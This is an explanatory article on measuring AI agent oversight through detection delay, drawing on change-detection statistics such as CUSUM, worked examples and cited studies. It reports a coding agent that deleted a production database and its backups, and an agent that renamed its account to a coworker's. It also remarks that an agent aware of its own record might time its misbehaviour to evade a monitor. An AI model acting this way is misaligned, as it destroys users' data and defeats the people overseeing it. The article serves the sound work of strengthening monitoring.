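# Detection delay as a measure of AI agent oversight

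## What detection delay measures and what an error rate leaves out

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as calling software tools or editing files. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent takes a goal in plain language, breaks it into steps and works through them with little supervision, often with permission to change files, databases or accounts. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, the methods page of a 2025 survey of 30 such products, includes Claude Code, ChatGPT Agent and Microsoft Copilot Studio as examples.

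*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) uses "oversight" to mean supervision that lets people recognise an AI agent's failures and deal with them. People can set limits before the agent starts, watch it while it works, or audit the results afterwards. A monitor is any process, automated or human, that watches an agent and can raise an alarm. It might be a check against a list of forbidden commands, a second language model that reads every action, or an engineer reading a log file.

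A few terms recur in any discussion of how good a monitor is:

- Onset is the moment at which the agent's behaviour first goes wrong.
- An alarm is the monitor's signal that something is wrong. An alarm about an agent that is behaving properly is a false alarm.
- Detection delay is the time from onset to alarm, in tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes), steps, tasks or hours.
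- Response delay is the time from the alarm to the moment someone stops or corrects the agent.
- Recall is the share of real errors that raise an alarm at all.
- The error rate is the share of a monitor's verdicts that are wrong, whether misses or false alarms, regardless of when they come.
- AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the probability that a monitor scores a random bad case above a random good one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

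Evaluators usually compute recall, the error rate and AUC from one verdict or one score for each finished run, so these metrics don't take time into account.

### Two monitors with the same error rate

Suppose a company gives an agent 1,000 jobs. On 100 of them, the agent starts to corrupt a customer database, one record per step, and continues for 200 steps unless stopped. Two monitors watch the same jobs. Each catches the corruption on 90 of the 100 jobs and raises 9 false alarms on the other 900. Both have a recall of 90% and an error rate of 1.9% (10 misses and 9 false alarms in 1,000 jobs). When they catch the corruption, the first monitor raises its alarm 1 step after the corruption starts, and the second raises its alarm 40 steps after. Assume for now that an alarm stops the agent at once.

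On the jobs where it is caught, the agent damages 90 records with the fast monitor and 3,600 with the slow one. With either monitor, it damages 200 records on each of the ten missed jobs, which brings the totals to 2,090 and 5,600.

Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) give a similar example in *StepShield*, a benchmark of coding agents that go rogue. Two detectors each have 90% accuracy, but one flags at step 4 of 20 and the other at the last step. *StepShield* also proves that detectors with identical accuracy can differ in timing by any amount, and vice versa. The proof shows only what is possible, and real monitors with similar scores might still be about equally quick.

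A monitor can have high recall and still leave almost no time to act. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PrefixGuard*, compared several monitors on failed agent runs, with every threshold set to aim at false alarms on 10% of successful runs. On three of the four benchmarks, two older methods caught between 81% and 100% of the failures. PrefixGuard, their own monitor, caught between 56% and 93% across all four. But the older methods' alarms came just before the run ended. On the paper's scale for how early the first alert arrives, no older method averaged more than 0.12, while PrefixGuard averaged 0.15 to 0.39. The scale counts back from the end of the run, so it does not measure delay from onset.

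### Why delay alone misleads too

A monitor that always alarms has no delay, but it also stops all 900 healthy jobs. Quickest change detection, the branch of statistics that studies how to notice a change in a stream of data soon after it happens, is built around this trade-off. *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2011) describes a good procedure as one that minimises the loss from delay under a limit on the loss from false alarms, and says that too much effort to avoid false alarms makes the delay long. The field has standard procedures, such as CUSUM, and a lower bound on the delay that any procedure can reach at a given false-alarm rate.

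A monitor may need a very low false-alarm rate to be useful. In *RESCUE* (2026), a study of monitors for AI-controlled robots, one monitor raised an alarm on 87.9% of failed episodes. Given the loss from each unnecessary stop, using it would have been worthwhile only with a false-alarm rate of 1.01% or less. Its actual rate was 7.25%, so the robot did better without it.

Missed errors distort average delay in a less obvious way, because an error that never triggers an alarm has no delay to include in the average. A third monitor, added to the database example, recognises only crude errors. It catches 20 of the 100 errors, each after 1 step, with the same 9 false alarms. Its average delay is 1 step, the same as the fast monitor's, even though the agent damages 16,020 records.

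A detector can have a short average delay and still miss most of the events it is meant to catch. In *Disease surveillance using a hidden Markov model*, Watkins, Eagleson and colleagues (2009) tested outbreak detectors on simulated hepatitis A outbreaks added to real case counts from Western Australia. At a false-alarm rate of about one in a hundred outbreak-free days, the widely used algorithm EARS C2 took 3.0 days on average to raise an alarm but caught only 10.9% of the outbreaks. A hidden Markov model, which infers whether an area is in a normal or an outbreak state, took 7.3 days on average and caught 93.8%.

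To correct for this, Watkins and colleagues counted every miss as a delay of 28 days, and the averages became 25.3 and 8.6. This ranks the detectors sensibly, but the size of the gap depends on the choice of 28 days. Counting each miss as 14 days would give about 12.8 and 7.7 from the same data. *Automated real time constant-specificity surveillance for disease outbreaks* instead leaves misses out of the delay figures. *A case-association cluster detection and visualisation tool* counts a miss as an infinite delay and reports the median, which is finite as long as the detector catches more than half of the outbreaks. An average delay means little unless the reader knows how misses were counted.

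### The share of all errors caught within t

A better report avoids the choice. For each length of time t, it gives the share of all errors that raise an alarm within t of onset:

S(t) = (errors with an alarm no later than t after onset) ÷ (all errors)

Misses stay in the denominator for good. An alarm that comes before onset earns no credit, since at that point the agent has done nothing wrong. Alongside the curve stands the false-alarm budget: the rate of false alarms that the monitor is allowed, fixed before anyone measures its delay or recall. The three monitors then look like this:

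| Monitor | Average delay when it catches an error | Caught within 1 step | Caught within 40 steps | Records damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1 step | 90% | 90% | 2,090 |
| Slow | 40 steps | 0% | 90% | 5,600 |
| Crude errors only | 1 step | 20% | 20% | 16,020 |

Recall is the curve's final height, and the damage can also be calculated from the curve. At each step the agent ruins one more record on every job where no alarm has yet been raised, so the damage per error is the sum of 1 − S(t) over the 200 steps, starting at t = 0. For the fast monitor that sum is 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9, so 100 errors ruin 2,090 records. This calculation works only because the harm in the example accumulates at a steady rate. If the first wrong action did all the harm, only S(0) would matter. If no harm occurred until the job was finished and delivered, recall would be enough.

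Versions of the same measure appear in other work on problems where late alarms are worthless. The hit rate in *Targeted Event Detection* (2010) is the share of events with an alarm inside a fixed window after they begin. *Optimal Sequential Detection of Signals with Unknown Appearance and Disappearance Points* (2021) argues for using the probability of detection within a fixed interval, instead of average delay, in any safety-critical system with a required time-to-alert. In *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection*, Tajer and Heydari (2026) derive the best monitor by this measure and find that it depends on the window. If only the first observation after onset counts, the best rule uses only the current observation. With a longer window, combining evidence from several recent observations works better. A monitor tuned for t = 1 is therefore not generally the best one for t = 40, and a comparison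 at a single value of t can favor whichever monitor its designer had in mind.

Some published figures leave out missed runs and need converting first. Felicia and colleagues report an Early Intervention Rate, the share of detected rogue runs where the alarm comes within three steps of onset. Multiplying it by recall gives the share of all rogue runs caught that early, as the paper notes. A language model that judged each step had a rate of 0.89 and a recall of 95.4%, so it caught about 85% of all rogue runs within three steps. A set of 847 pattern-matching rules had a rate of 0.23 and a recall of 86.1%, so it caught about 20%.

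The false-alarm budget also needs a unit. In the database example, the rate was 1% per job. A monitor that alarmed at random on 1% of steps would also have a 1% false-alarm rate, but it would interrupt about 87% of healthy 200-step jobs. It would also catch a third of all errors within 40 steps by chance. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) makes the same conversion for text. For an answer of about 120 tokens, a false-alarm rate of 1% per answer requires a rate of roughly 1 in 10,000 per token. Statisticians usually state the budget as an average run length (ARL), which *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) defines as the expected number of observations before an alarm when nothing has changed. An ARL of 100 tokens is about a hundred times looser than a budget of 1% per answer, though both can be described as 1%.

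### From the error to containment

So far we have assumed that an alarm stops the agent at once. In practice, several stages separate the error from the end of the harm, and a faster monitor shortens only some of them. Suppose an agent deletes the wrong rows of a table at 10:00. The deletion first appears in a log at 10:10, and a monitor that reads the log every half hour raises an alarm at 10:30. An engineer opens the alert at 11:10 and revokes the agent's access at 11:15. The detection delay, from deletion to alarm, is 30 minutes, and the response delay, from alarm to revocation, is 45 minutes.

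The first ten minutes of the delay pass before the error leaves a trace the monitor can see. Access to more of the agent's work can shorten this period, but a better algorithm can't, because no monitor can react to an error without some visible sign of it.

How soon an alarm comes can depend as much on the schedule of checks as on the quality of the monitor. If onset falls at a random point between two checks, the wait for the next check averages half the interval. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) includes this wait as a separate term in its delay formula. Running checks only after the agent finishes adds more delay. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents reviews each interaction within 30 minutes of completion and then alerts teams to investigate. Under that arrangement, an error in the first minute of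 a two-hour session could go unflagged for almost two and a half hours, however accurate the monitor is.

The next stage is attention, when a person looks at the alert. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* describes automated monitors that either halt the agent or escalate to a person. Halting avoids the wait for human attention that escalation involves, but it stops healthy work whenever the alarm is false. Passi and Singh point out that a pause button is no use to people who cannot tell what the agent has done or when they should press it, so attention includes the time it takes to understand the alert. The last stage is containment, which means stopping the agent, cutting off its access, and undoing what it did where possible.

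A long response shrinks the relative advantage of a fast alarm. If people in the database example need another 60 steps to stop the agent after each alarm, the totals rise to 7,490 records with the fast monitor and 11,000 with the slow one. The difference is still 3,510 records, but the slow monitor now allows about 1.5 times the damage, down from 2.7 times. A company with money for one improvement might do better to spend it on speeding up the response.

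The unit of time matters because agents work at very different speeds. Modgil (2026), in *Bistable by Construction*, timed a small model on debugging tasks and found a median of 1.53 seconds between actions. At that pace, a delay of 40 steps is about a minute. Where a person must approve each action, 40 steps can take hours. Such a difference in speed can make a monitor useless. Modgil replayed 20 recorded agent runs at different speeds past a monitor whose internal score faded with a half-life of 150 seconds. The monitor alarmed almost constantly when actions were a second or less apart, and never when they were 150 seconds or more apart. A CUSUM that counted observations rather than elapsed time raised the same alarms at every speed.

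Detection delay is best measured in steps when each action does harm, and in hours when people have to respond or when the harm continues without the agent, as with a leaked password. Sometimes even a delay of one step is too long. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* describes such a case at PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental firms. Its founder said that a coding agent deleted the production database and its backups with a single call to the cloud provider, which led to a 30-hour outage.

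### Two answers to test

Does detection delay, at a stated false-alarm rate, judge the oversight of agents better than the share of errors caught?

One answer is that delay should be the main measure for deployed agents. They act on live systems, and their errors often continue to do damage until somebody intervenes. A monitor that detects an error only at the end of the run records the damage without limiting it. This view predates these agents. In *Activity Monitoring*, a talk about fraud detection and similar tasks, Provost (2001) called the timeliness of alarms critical and wanted false alarms counted per unit of time.

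One argument against measuring delay separately is that accuracy measures already suffice. The monitors that catch more errors may also catch them sooner, in which case measuring delay adds work and little information. StepShield gives this argument some support, even though Felicia and colleagues write that accuracy cannot reveal the gap in timing between their detectors. The language-model judge had an accuracy of 0.95 and the pattern rules 0.54, and all four detectors rank in the same order by accuracy as by Early Intervention Rate. PrefixGuard supports the opposite view. Measuring delay also requires someone to decide when an error began, which an error rate does not require. And for agents whose work has no effect until a final check, or whose worst actions are irreversible, what matters is whether the monitor gives the right verdict before the action goes through, which an error rate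 measures directly.

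## A worked example: noticing that an agent has started to fail more often

Suppose an accounting firm uses an agent to file invoices, and an automatic test shows after each task whether the agent succeeded. The agent normally fails 2% of its tasks. Then an update breaks one of its tools, and from then on it fails 10%. The firm doesn't know this has happened, and wants an alarm soon after the change with few false alarms before it. The onset is the first task at the higher failure rate, whether or not that task fails.

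One failure is weak evidence of a change, since the agent failed one task in 50 even before onset. A monitor that raised an alarm at every failure would detect the change after only 10 tasks on average, but its ARL, the mean number of tasks between false alarms, would be just 50. A longer ARL requires combining evidence from many tasks. A standard way to do this is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which E. S. Page of the University of Cambridge published in 1954 for inspecting factory output.

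### Adding up the evidence

CUSUM starts from a likelihood ratio: the probability of an outcome at the higher failure rate, divided by its probability at the normal rate. For a failure the ratio is 10% ÷ 2% = 5. For a success it is 90% ÷ 98% = 0.918. The method adds up the natural logarithms of these ratios, so a failure adds ln 5 = 1.61 and a success subtracts 0.085. The running total S starts at zero and never falls below it:

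S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + ln(likelihood ratio of task t))

The monitor raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, a survey of the field, explain that this works because the sum of the logarithms drifts down before a change and up after it. Each task changes the sum by an average of −0.051 at a 2% failure rate and +0.084 at a 10% failure rate. The floor at zero stops a long healthy period from building up a large negative total, which would delay the alarm when the failure rate rose.

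Here is a short run with a threshold of 6.9:

| Tasks | Outcome | S afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | success | 0 |
| 2 | failure | 1.61 |
| 3–21 | 19 successes | 0 |
| 22 | failure | 1.61 |
| 23–24 | 2 successes | 1.44 |
| 25 | failure | 3.05 |
| 26–29 | 4 successes | 2.71 |
| 30 | failure | 4.32 |
| 31–32 | 2 successes | 4.15 |
| 33 | failure | 5.76 |
| 34–36 | 3 successes | 5.50 |
| 37 | failure | 7.11 (alarm) |

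The failure at task 2 has no effect on the later alarm, because 19 successes cancel it. Five failures within 16 tasks trigger the alarm. That is more than expected even from an agent that fails 10% of the time, and most alarms take longer.

### What the threshold guarantees

The table's threshold, ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9, guarantees an ARL of at least 1,000 tasks. A betting game shows why. Before each task, a new gambler arrives with $1 and bets all of it that the agent has got worse. A failure multiplies the gambler's money by 5, and a success multiplies it by 0.918. The gambler then bets everything on each later task in the same way.

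While the agent is healthy, the game is fair because 0.02 × 5 + 0.98 × 0.918 = 1. The gamblers therefore neither win nor lose on average, and their combined money grows by an average of $1 per task, the dollar each newcomer brings. If the alarm sounds when the combined money reaches $1,000, an average of at least 1,000 gamblers must have arrived by then, so the ARL is at least 1,000 tasks. Statisticians call this rule the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, and Veeravalli and Banerjee give the formal proof.

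CUSUM tracks only the richest gambler, and S is the logarithm of that gambler's money. One gambler can't have more than the whole group, so CUSUM's alarm at $1,000 never comes before the group's, and its ARL is at least as long.

### How short the delay can be

The information rate is the average evidence for a change that each observation after onset supplies, in nats (units of natural logarithm). Statisticians also call it the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For the invoice agent it is 0.1 × 1.609 − 0.9 × 0.085 = 0.084 nats per task. The total has to climb to 6.9 at about 0.084 per task, which suggests a simple estimate:

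delay ≈ ln(ARL) ÷ information rate = 6.91 ÷ 0.0843 ≈ 82 tasks

This expression is also a lower bound, in a limited sense. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, a later survey by Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), states that no procedure can improve on it by more than a fraction that shrinks to zero as the ARL grows. Other researchers have estimated the same bound on real text.

The top of the fraction is the amount of evidence needed to stay within the false-alarm budget, and the bottom is the information rate, which is how fast the agent's outcomes provide that evidence. Raising the ARL from 1,000 tasks to 10,000 cuts false alarms tenfold but lengthens the delay only from 82 tasks to about 109. The information rate matters much more, because halving it doubles the delay. Over 82 tasks the invoice agent fails about eight times, six or seven more than it would have when healthy.

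At an ARL of 1,000, however, the formula is much too pessimistic. For an agent this simple it is possible to work out the ARL and the mean delay directly, treating a failure as exactly cancelling 19 successes (the true figure is 18.9):

| Threshold | ARL | Mean delay |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4 | about 1,060 tasks | 38 tasks |
| 6.9 | about 33,700 tasks | 78 tasks |

A threshold of 6.9 guarantees an ARL of at least 1,000, but the actual ARL is more than 30 times that. If the firm trusts its model of the agent, it can lower the threshold to 3.4, keep an ARL of about 1,000 and find the fault in 38 tasks, less than half of the supposed minimum. Delays were also shorter than predicted in Veeravalli and Banerjee's simulations of a related procedure. When the probability of a false alarm was 12%, even a more refined formula predicted a delay of 10.3 observations, compared with 6.9 in the simulation.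 When the probability was about six in a million, the formula predicted 30.2 observations and the simulation gave 27.6.

The formula is better at predicting how much delay a stricter budget adds. Between the two rows of the table, it predicts 41 extra tasks, and the direct calculation gives 40. Its absolute figures are useful for comparing monitors but are poor forecasts of how long a firm will wait.

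### Occasional checks and imperfect reviewers

Suppose the firm now checks only one task in ten instead of every task. The formula still gives a delay of 82 checks, but these now take about 820 tasks. False alarms also become rarer, because an ARL of 1,000 checks is now an ARL of 10,000 tasks. If the firm accepts one false alarm per 1,000 tasks, it needs an ARL of only 100 checks, and the delay falls to about 550 tasks.

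Skipping checks selectively works better than checking a fixed fraction. Veeravalli and Banerjee describe a rule that skips observations only while the estimated probability of a change is low. In their simulations, the rule cut the number of observations before the change by more than half and kept the delay within 10% of the delay with full checking. It did substantially better than skipping observations on a fixed schedule.

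Suppose a person, rather than the automatic test, checks every task. The reviewer catches 70% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of successes. The reviewer therefore flags 0.02 × 0.7 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.3% of tasks when the agent is healthy and 11.5% after onset. This rise is much harder to notice than a rise from 2% to 10%. Each flagged task adds 0.60 to the total and each unflagged task subtracts 0.057, so the information rate drops to 0.019 nats and the formula's delay rises to about 370 tasks. The formula exaggerates the difference when the ARL is actually 1,000. A closer approximation gives about 37 tasks for the perfect test and 110 for the reviewer, so the delay roughly triples.

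The firm could improve the reviewer in two ways:

| Checker | Information rate (nats per task) | Delay by the formula, ARL 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect test | 0.084 | 82 tasks |
| Catches 70%, wrongly flags 5% | 0.019 | 370 tasks |
| Catches 100%, wrongly flags 5% | 0.035 | 198 tasks |
| Catches 70%, wrongly flags 1% | 0.041 | 168 tasks |

Cutting the rate of wrong flags to 1% helps more than catching every failure. Most tasks succeed even after the agent starts to fail more often, so wrong flags on successes easily obscure the signal from real failures.

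A checker's error rates therefore help determine the detection delay, but a single combined error rate is a poor guide to it. When the agent is healthy, the original reviewer gives a wrong verdict on 5.5% of tasks, while a reviewer who never flags anything is wrong on only 2%. Yet a monitor that relied on the second reviewer's verdicts would never raise an alarm.

The example also gives some support to the view that timing needs no separate measurement. If evaluators know how often a checker misses failures, how often it flags successes and how far the failure rate is likely to rise, they can calculate the delay without recording when any alarm came. This calculation assumes, as the example does, that the fault lasts, the tasks are independent and the checker makes mistakes at steady rates.

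### What the classical results prove

Page wanted a scheme that inspectors could easily use, and he did not prove that CUSUM was the best possible method. He judged it by its ARL in two situations. When the factory's output was good, the ARL measured the expense of false alarms. When the output was bad, it measured the delay before anyone intervened, and so the amount of scrap produced in the meantime.

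Shiryaev (1963), in *On Optimum Methods in Quickest Detection Problems*, turned the trade-off into an optimisation problem, minimising the mean delay for a set probability of false alarm. This requires a probability distribution for when the fault begins. For example, each task might have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the one where it begins. The best rule tracks the probability that the fault has already begun, given everything observed so far, and raises an alarm when that probability is high enough. In this example, a failure on the first task raises the probability from 0.1% to 0.5%.

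Veeravalli and Banerjee show that the same rule minimises a single cost:

cost = mean delay + λ × probability of a false alarm

Here λ is the penalty for a false alarm, measured in tasks of delay. If λ is 100 and the probability of a change has reached 50%, raising an alarm now has an expected penalty of 50. Waiting for one more task has an expected penalty of 0.5, plus any penalty expected later. The best rule is to choose the option with the lower total expected penalty at each task.

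The cost includes the probability of a false alarm but has no term for misses. A permanent fault is always caught eventually, so in this theory a miss is a very long delay. Errors that are not lasting changes need a different treatment. The cost also assumes that each additional task of delay does the same harm. Xie and colleagues mention versions with an exponential penalty, for faults whose effects compound.

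Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, proposed simple rules for cases where nobody can say how likely onset is. Lorden's criterion is a rule's average delay when the onset time and the outcomes before it are the worst possible for that rule. Lorden showed that, under a limit on false alarms, CUSUM approaches the best possible result as the ARL grows. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, then proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by this criterion, not just in the limit. Ritov (1990), in *Decision Theoretic Optimality of the Cusum Procedure*, gave a second proof by showing that CUSUM is the best Bayesian rule when the onset is generated in one particular way.

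Pollak (1985), in *Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution*, used a less pessimistic criterion. It still assumes the worst onset, but averages over the outcomes before the onset, given that no false alarm has yet occurred. Pollak found a rule whose gap to the best possible delay shrinks to zero as the ARL grows. The exact solution for a given ARL was known only in special cases until Tajer (2026), in *Pollak's Minimax Quickest Change Detection*, found it in general. Near-optimal rules resemble the betting game above, except that the newcomers' stakes and the alarm threshold can vary between observations. The solution includes explicit formulas for some success-or-failure models like the invoice agent. In one of these models, the best rule strictly beats every Shiryaev–Roberts rule with a constant threshold.

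The choice between these criteria depends on how onset comes about. Moustakides (2008), in *Sequential Change Detection Revisited*, put them in one framework by treating the time of onset as random. In Veeravalli and Banerjee's summary of the result, an adversary picks the time of onset to make the delay as long as possible. This gives Lorden's criterion if the adversary can see the observations, and Pollak's if the adversary knows only how well the monitor performs. Shiryaev's criterion uses a fixed distribution for the time of onset, which leaves the adversary no choice.

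Lorden's criterion seems too pessimistic for the invoice agent, because an accidental fault isn't timed to avoid detection. It fits better when an agent can see its own record and might deliberately misbehave. For CUSUM, at least, the choice of criterion doesn't affect the result, because the worst case under both is a change that occurs when S is at zero, typically after a run of successes.

### Unknown faults, clustered failures and changing work

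The classical proofs assume that the firm knows the failure rate before and after the change and that tasks are independent, but none of these assumptions is safe with agents.

The agent's behaviour after a change is the hardest to know in advance. Suppose the firm tunes its CUSUM for a rise to 10%, but the rate rises only to 5%. The effects of failures and successes on S then almost exactly cancel on average, so S has practically no drift and the alarm comes only when failures happen to cluster. With the threshold at 6.9, the mean delay is about 410 tasks instead of 78. Much of this delay is unavoidable, because even a perfectly tuned monitor would gain only 0.016 nats per task from a rise to 5%. If the rate rises to less than 5%, S drifts downwards, as it does when the agent is healthy.

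One remedy is the generalised likelihood ratio. After each task, the monitor searches every possible onset and new failure rate for the combination that best fits the record, and scores that combination. Veeravalli and Banerjee report that in standard models this does as well, in the limit of a long ARL, as a monitor given the new rate in advance. The drawback is the computation, because the monitor generally has to keep the whole record and search it again after every task. Searching only a recent window reduces the work, but the best window length depends on the size of the change, which is unknown.

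A less demanding option is to run a few copies of the procedure side by side, tuned for failure rates of, say, 4%, 10% and 30%, and average their scores before taking the logarithm. If only one of three copies responds, its score must be three times as high to trigger the alarm. This adds ln 3 = 1.1 to the evidence required, or about 13 more tasks in the invoice example.

Even more simply, the firm can choose the smallest rise in the failure rate that it cares about and tune the test for that. Veeravalli and Banerjee describe robust tests of this kind, which are tuned for the hardest case to detect within a stated range. For some ranges and moderate false-alarm rates, these tests perform significantly better than the generalised likelihood ratio test, and they only need to store the running total.

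Many agents don't produce a clear success or failure. The monitor may instead have a log of tool calls or a long text, and nobody can write down the probability of either. Xie and colleagues describe training a neural network to estimate the likelihood ratio directly from samples of the data before and after a change. This requires examples of the bad behaviour, which a firm may not have for a fault it has never seen. The network's estimates will also contain errors, so the bets in the game above may no longer be fair. The firm would then have to set the threshold by testing on healthy runs, because the guarantee behind ln 1,000 would no longer hold.

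Clustered failures cause a different problem. If the invoice agent fails only when a shared database goes down, and an outage once every 250 tasks ruins five tasks in a row, its failure rate is still 2%. But five failures in a row add 8.05 to S, so every outage sets off an alarm, and the ARL is about 250 tasks instead of at least 1,000.

A generalised CUSUM handles dependence between outcomes by using the probability of each outcome given all the earlier ones. The delay formula still holds in the limit, with a long-run average of the evidence as the information rate. However, the method requires a model of the dependence, and Veeravalli and Banerjee point out that the monitor must store the entire history unless each outcome depends only on a fixed number of the most recent ones.

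A change in the work can look just like a change in the agent. If the firm starts to send in scanned invoices, on which the agent has always failed 10% of the time, S climbs exactly as it would if a tool had broken. Using a separate normal failure rate for each type of task would fix this, if the firm has enough past tasks of each type to estimate each rate.

A small error in the assumed normal failure rate can greatly reduce the ARL. If the healthy agent fails 3% of its tasks rather than 2%, the ARL at a threshold of 3.4 drops from about 1,060 tasks to about 380. At a threshold of 6.9, it drops from 33,700 to about 3,800, which is still above 1,000 only because the threshold was so cautious.

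### Guarantees without a full model

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, keep the betting game but drop most of the assumptions behind it. An e-detector is a running score M that is never negative and that satisfies one condition while nothing has changed. At whatever time τ one decides to stop, the expected score is no greater than the expected number of observations so far:

E[M_τ] ≤ E[τ]

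An alarm when M reaches 1,000 then guarantees an ARL of at least 1,000, by the same argument as for the gamblers. The bets no longer have to be fair, but they must not favour the gamblers. The invoice agent meets this condition if, before onset, its chance of failing the next task never exceeds 2%, whatever has happened so far. The tasks need not be independent or equally difficult. The database outages would still break the guarantee, because after the first failure in an outage, the next task is almost certain to fail too.

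Shin and colleagues tried their method on the point margins of the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team whose results are hard to fit with any standard distribution. They assumed only that no margin exceeded 80 points and that the average before the change was −1 or lower. With an ARL of at least 1,000 games, the method detected an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team.

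The drawback is a longer delay when the firm could have trusted its model. The e-detector argument protects the CUSUM with a threshold of 6.9, while the one with a threshold of 3.4 depends on a correct model of the healthy agent. In the invoice example, the higher threshold adds 40 tasks to the delay.

When the new failure rate is unknown, the monitor can average several e-detectors, and the result is still an e-detector. According to *Sequential change-point detection* (2022), the number of e-detectors needed depends on the threshold and on the gap between normal and abnormal behaviour. Shin and colleagues prove a much more general guarantee about false alarms than about delay. Their near-optimal delay bounds cover only special cases, and the analysis typically assumes that observations after the change are independent of those before it. A company could therefore have a guarantee about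 false alarms without knowing how long the monitor will take to detect a real change.

### Applying the theory to language models

Yao Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that deployed language models need this kind of monitoring. A model that tests well before release may not keep performing well, because developers update it and its users, tools, and documents change. Evaluators usually ask whether a particular answer is good. Xie wants them also to ask, "Has the system's behavior changed?"

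In Xie's scheme, the operator reduces each interaction to a score, such as a measure of reliability or a count of human corrections. The operator then estimates how that score behaves in normal use and runs an alarm on the scores as they arrive. An alarm might lead to human review, an audit or the suspension of a feature. Xie accepts that interactions depend on one another, and suggests looking for a change in how each score depends on the past rather than assuming a fixed distribution.

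This is a sensible way to look for a lasting decline, like the one in the invoice example. Xie distinguishes such declines from isolated errors. But the article is a short discussion piece with no experiment, so it gives no evidence about how long the delay would be with a real model or whether a useful score would be easy to find.

*Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (Anand and Singh, November 2026) does report delays. It simulates a team of agents that relies on a tool which can silently get worse. At each step, a monitor receives a yes-or-no warning signal, which is positive on 2% of steps when the tool is healthy and more often when it is degraded. The monitor updates the probability that the tool has degraded, as in Shiryaev's method, and the delay ends when that probability reaches 90%.

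With 200 simulated runs per setting, the mean delay fell steadily as the signal improved:

| Chance of a warning when the tool is degraded | Mean delay (observations) |
|---|---|
| 30% | 5.1 |
| 50% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 1.3 |
| 99% | 1.0 |

The delay falls as the information rate rises, as the theory predicts. From the top row to the bottom row, the rate rises from 0.58 to 3.8 nats per observation, a factor of 6.6, while the delay falls by a factor of 4.9. The delay could hardly have fallen further, since the monitor needs at least one observation.

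The delays are probably unrealistically short, because each run starts with the monitor's probability that the tool has degraded already at 50%. In the 30% setting, a warning on the first observation raises that probability to 94% and ends the run. After a long period without warnings, the probability would settle at about 7%, and one warning would raise it only to about 62%.

Anand and Singh also state that they did not estimate a false-alarm rate or an ARL, which makes one of their tests hard to interpret. They set some monitors to assume that a degraded tool produces a warning 70% of the time, when the true figure was 90%. In two of three settings, these monitors detected the problem slightly sooner than the correctly specified ones, for example after 1.13 observations instead of 1.23. The differences are small enough to be chance. They could also be real, because under the lower assumed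 rate, a step without a warning is weaker evidence that the tool is healthy. That would make true alarms earlier, but it could also cause more false alarms, and the delays alone can't show whether it did.

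## How errors arrive during an agent's work and how much time they leave

In the invoice example, a fault raises the failure rate once and lasts until someone fixes it. Agents also go wrong in other ways, and a fast alarm is worth more for some than for others. Five patterns matter for monitoring:

- A single irreversible act. An agent pays a supplier, loses the confirmation and pays again.
- A fault that persists. An agent misreads a currency setting early in a job and converts every later amount wrongly.
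- A slow drift. An agent with the job of cutting cloud costs starts by shutting down idle servers and gradually moves on to servers that people still use.
- A cascade. One agent invents a sales figure, a second builds a forecast on it, and a third orders stock to match the forecast.
- The same fault in many copies. An update breaks a tool that 100 copies of an agent share, and all of them start to fail at once.

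Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, looked for similar patterns in 95 failed runs, most of them by teams of agents answering research questions. A language model, Claude, read each run in full, traced the failure to the earliest fault that led to it, and recorded how the fault developed. Five of the study's seven categories concern how errors arrive and spread, and a run can belong to several:

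| Category | Meaning | Failed runs (of 95) |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | The agent keeps wrong information and reuses it | 74 |
| Repeated exposure | More steps bring more chances of an error | 38 |
| Drift | The agent moves away from its goal, plan or rules | 36 |
| Cascade | One error influences several later events | 23 |
| External impact | Restoring the agent's own state leaves some consequences in place | 0 |

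Contamination, which corresponds to the persistent fault, was by far the most common. The zero for external impact reflects the tasks, since in 92 of the runs no action touched a shared or outside system. These runs therefore can't show how often agents do irreversible damage. Wang and colleagues also had no human check on most of Claude's labels. They could compare where Claude located the fault with existing human labels in 88 runs, and the two agreed within one step in 59% of them.

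One run can combine several patterns. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, where some code was. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply, mistakenly believing it had asked the right person. Resetting the agent's memory would not have undone the renaming, which changed a shared system.

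The list has no separate category for one fault repeated across many runs, but Wang and colleagues found an example. In 26 of 58 runs of a system called Magentic-One, the model provider's content filter crashed the coordinating agent. In 25 of those runs, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. Human annotators blamed a different agent for 21 of the 25 failures. Anyone reviewing these runs one at a time could easily miss the common cause.

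### The chance of a first error at each step

The hazard is the chance that the first error happens at a given step, provided that none has happened before. If the hazard is the same at every step, then:

chance of N steps without an error = (1 − hazard)^N

With a hazard of 1% per step, an agent has a 90% chance of getting through 10 steps without an error, a 50% chance of getting through 69, and a 37% chance of getting through 100.

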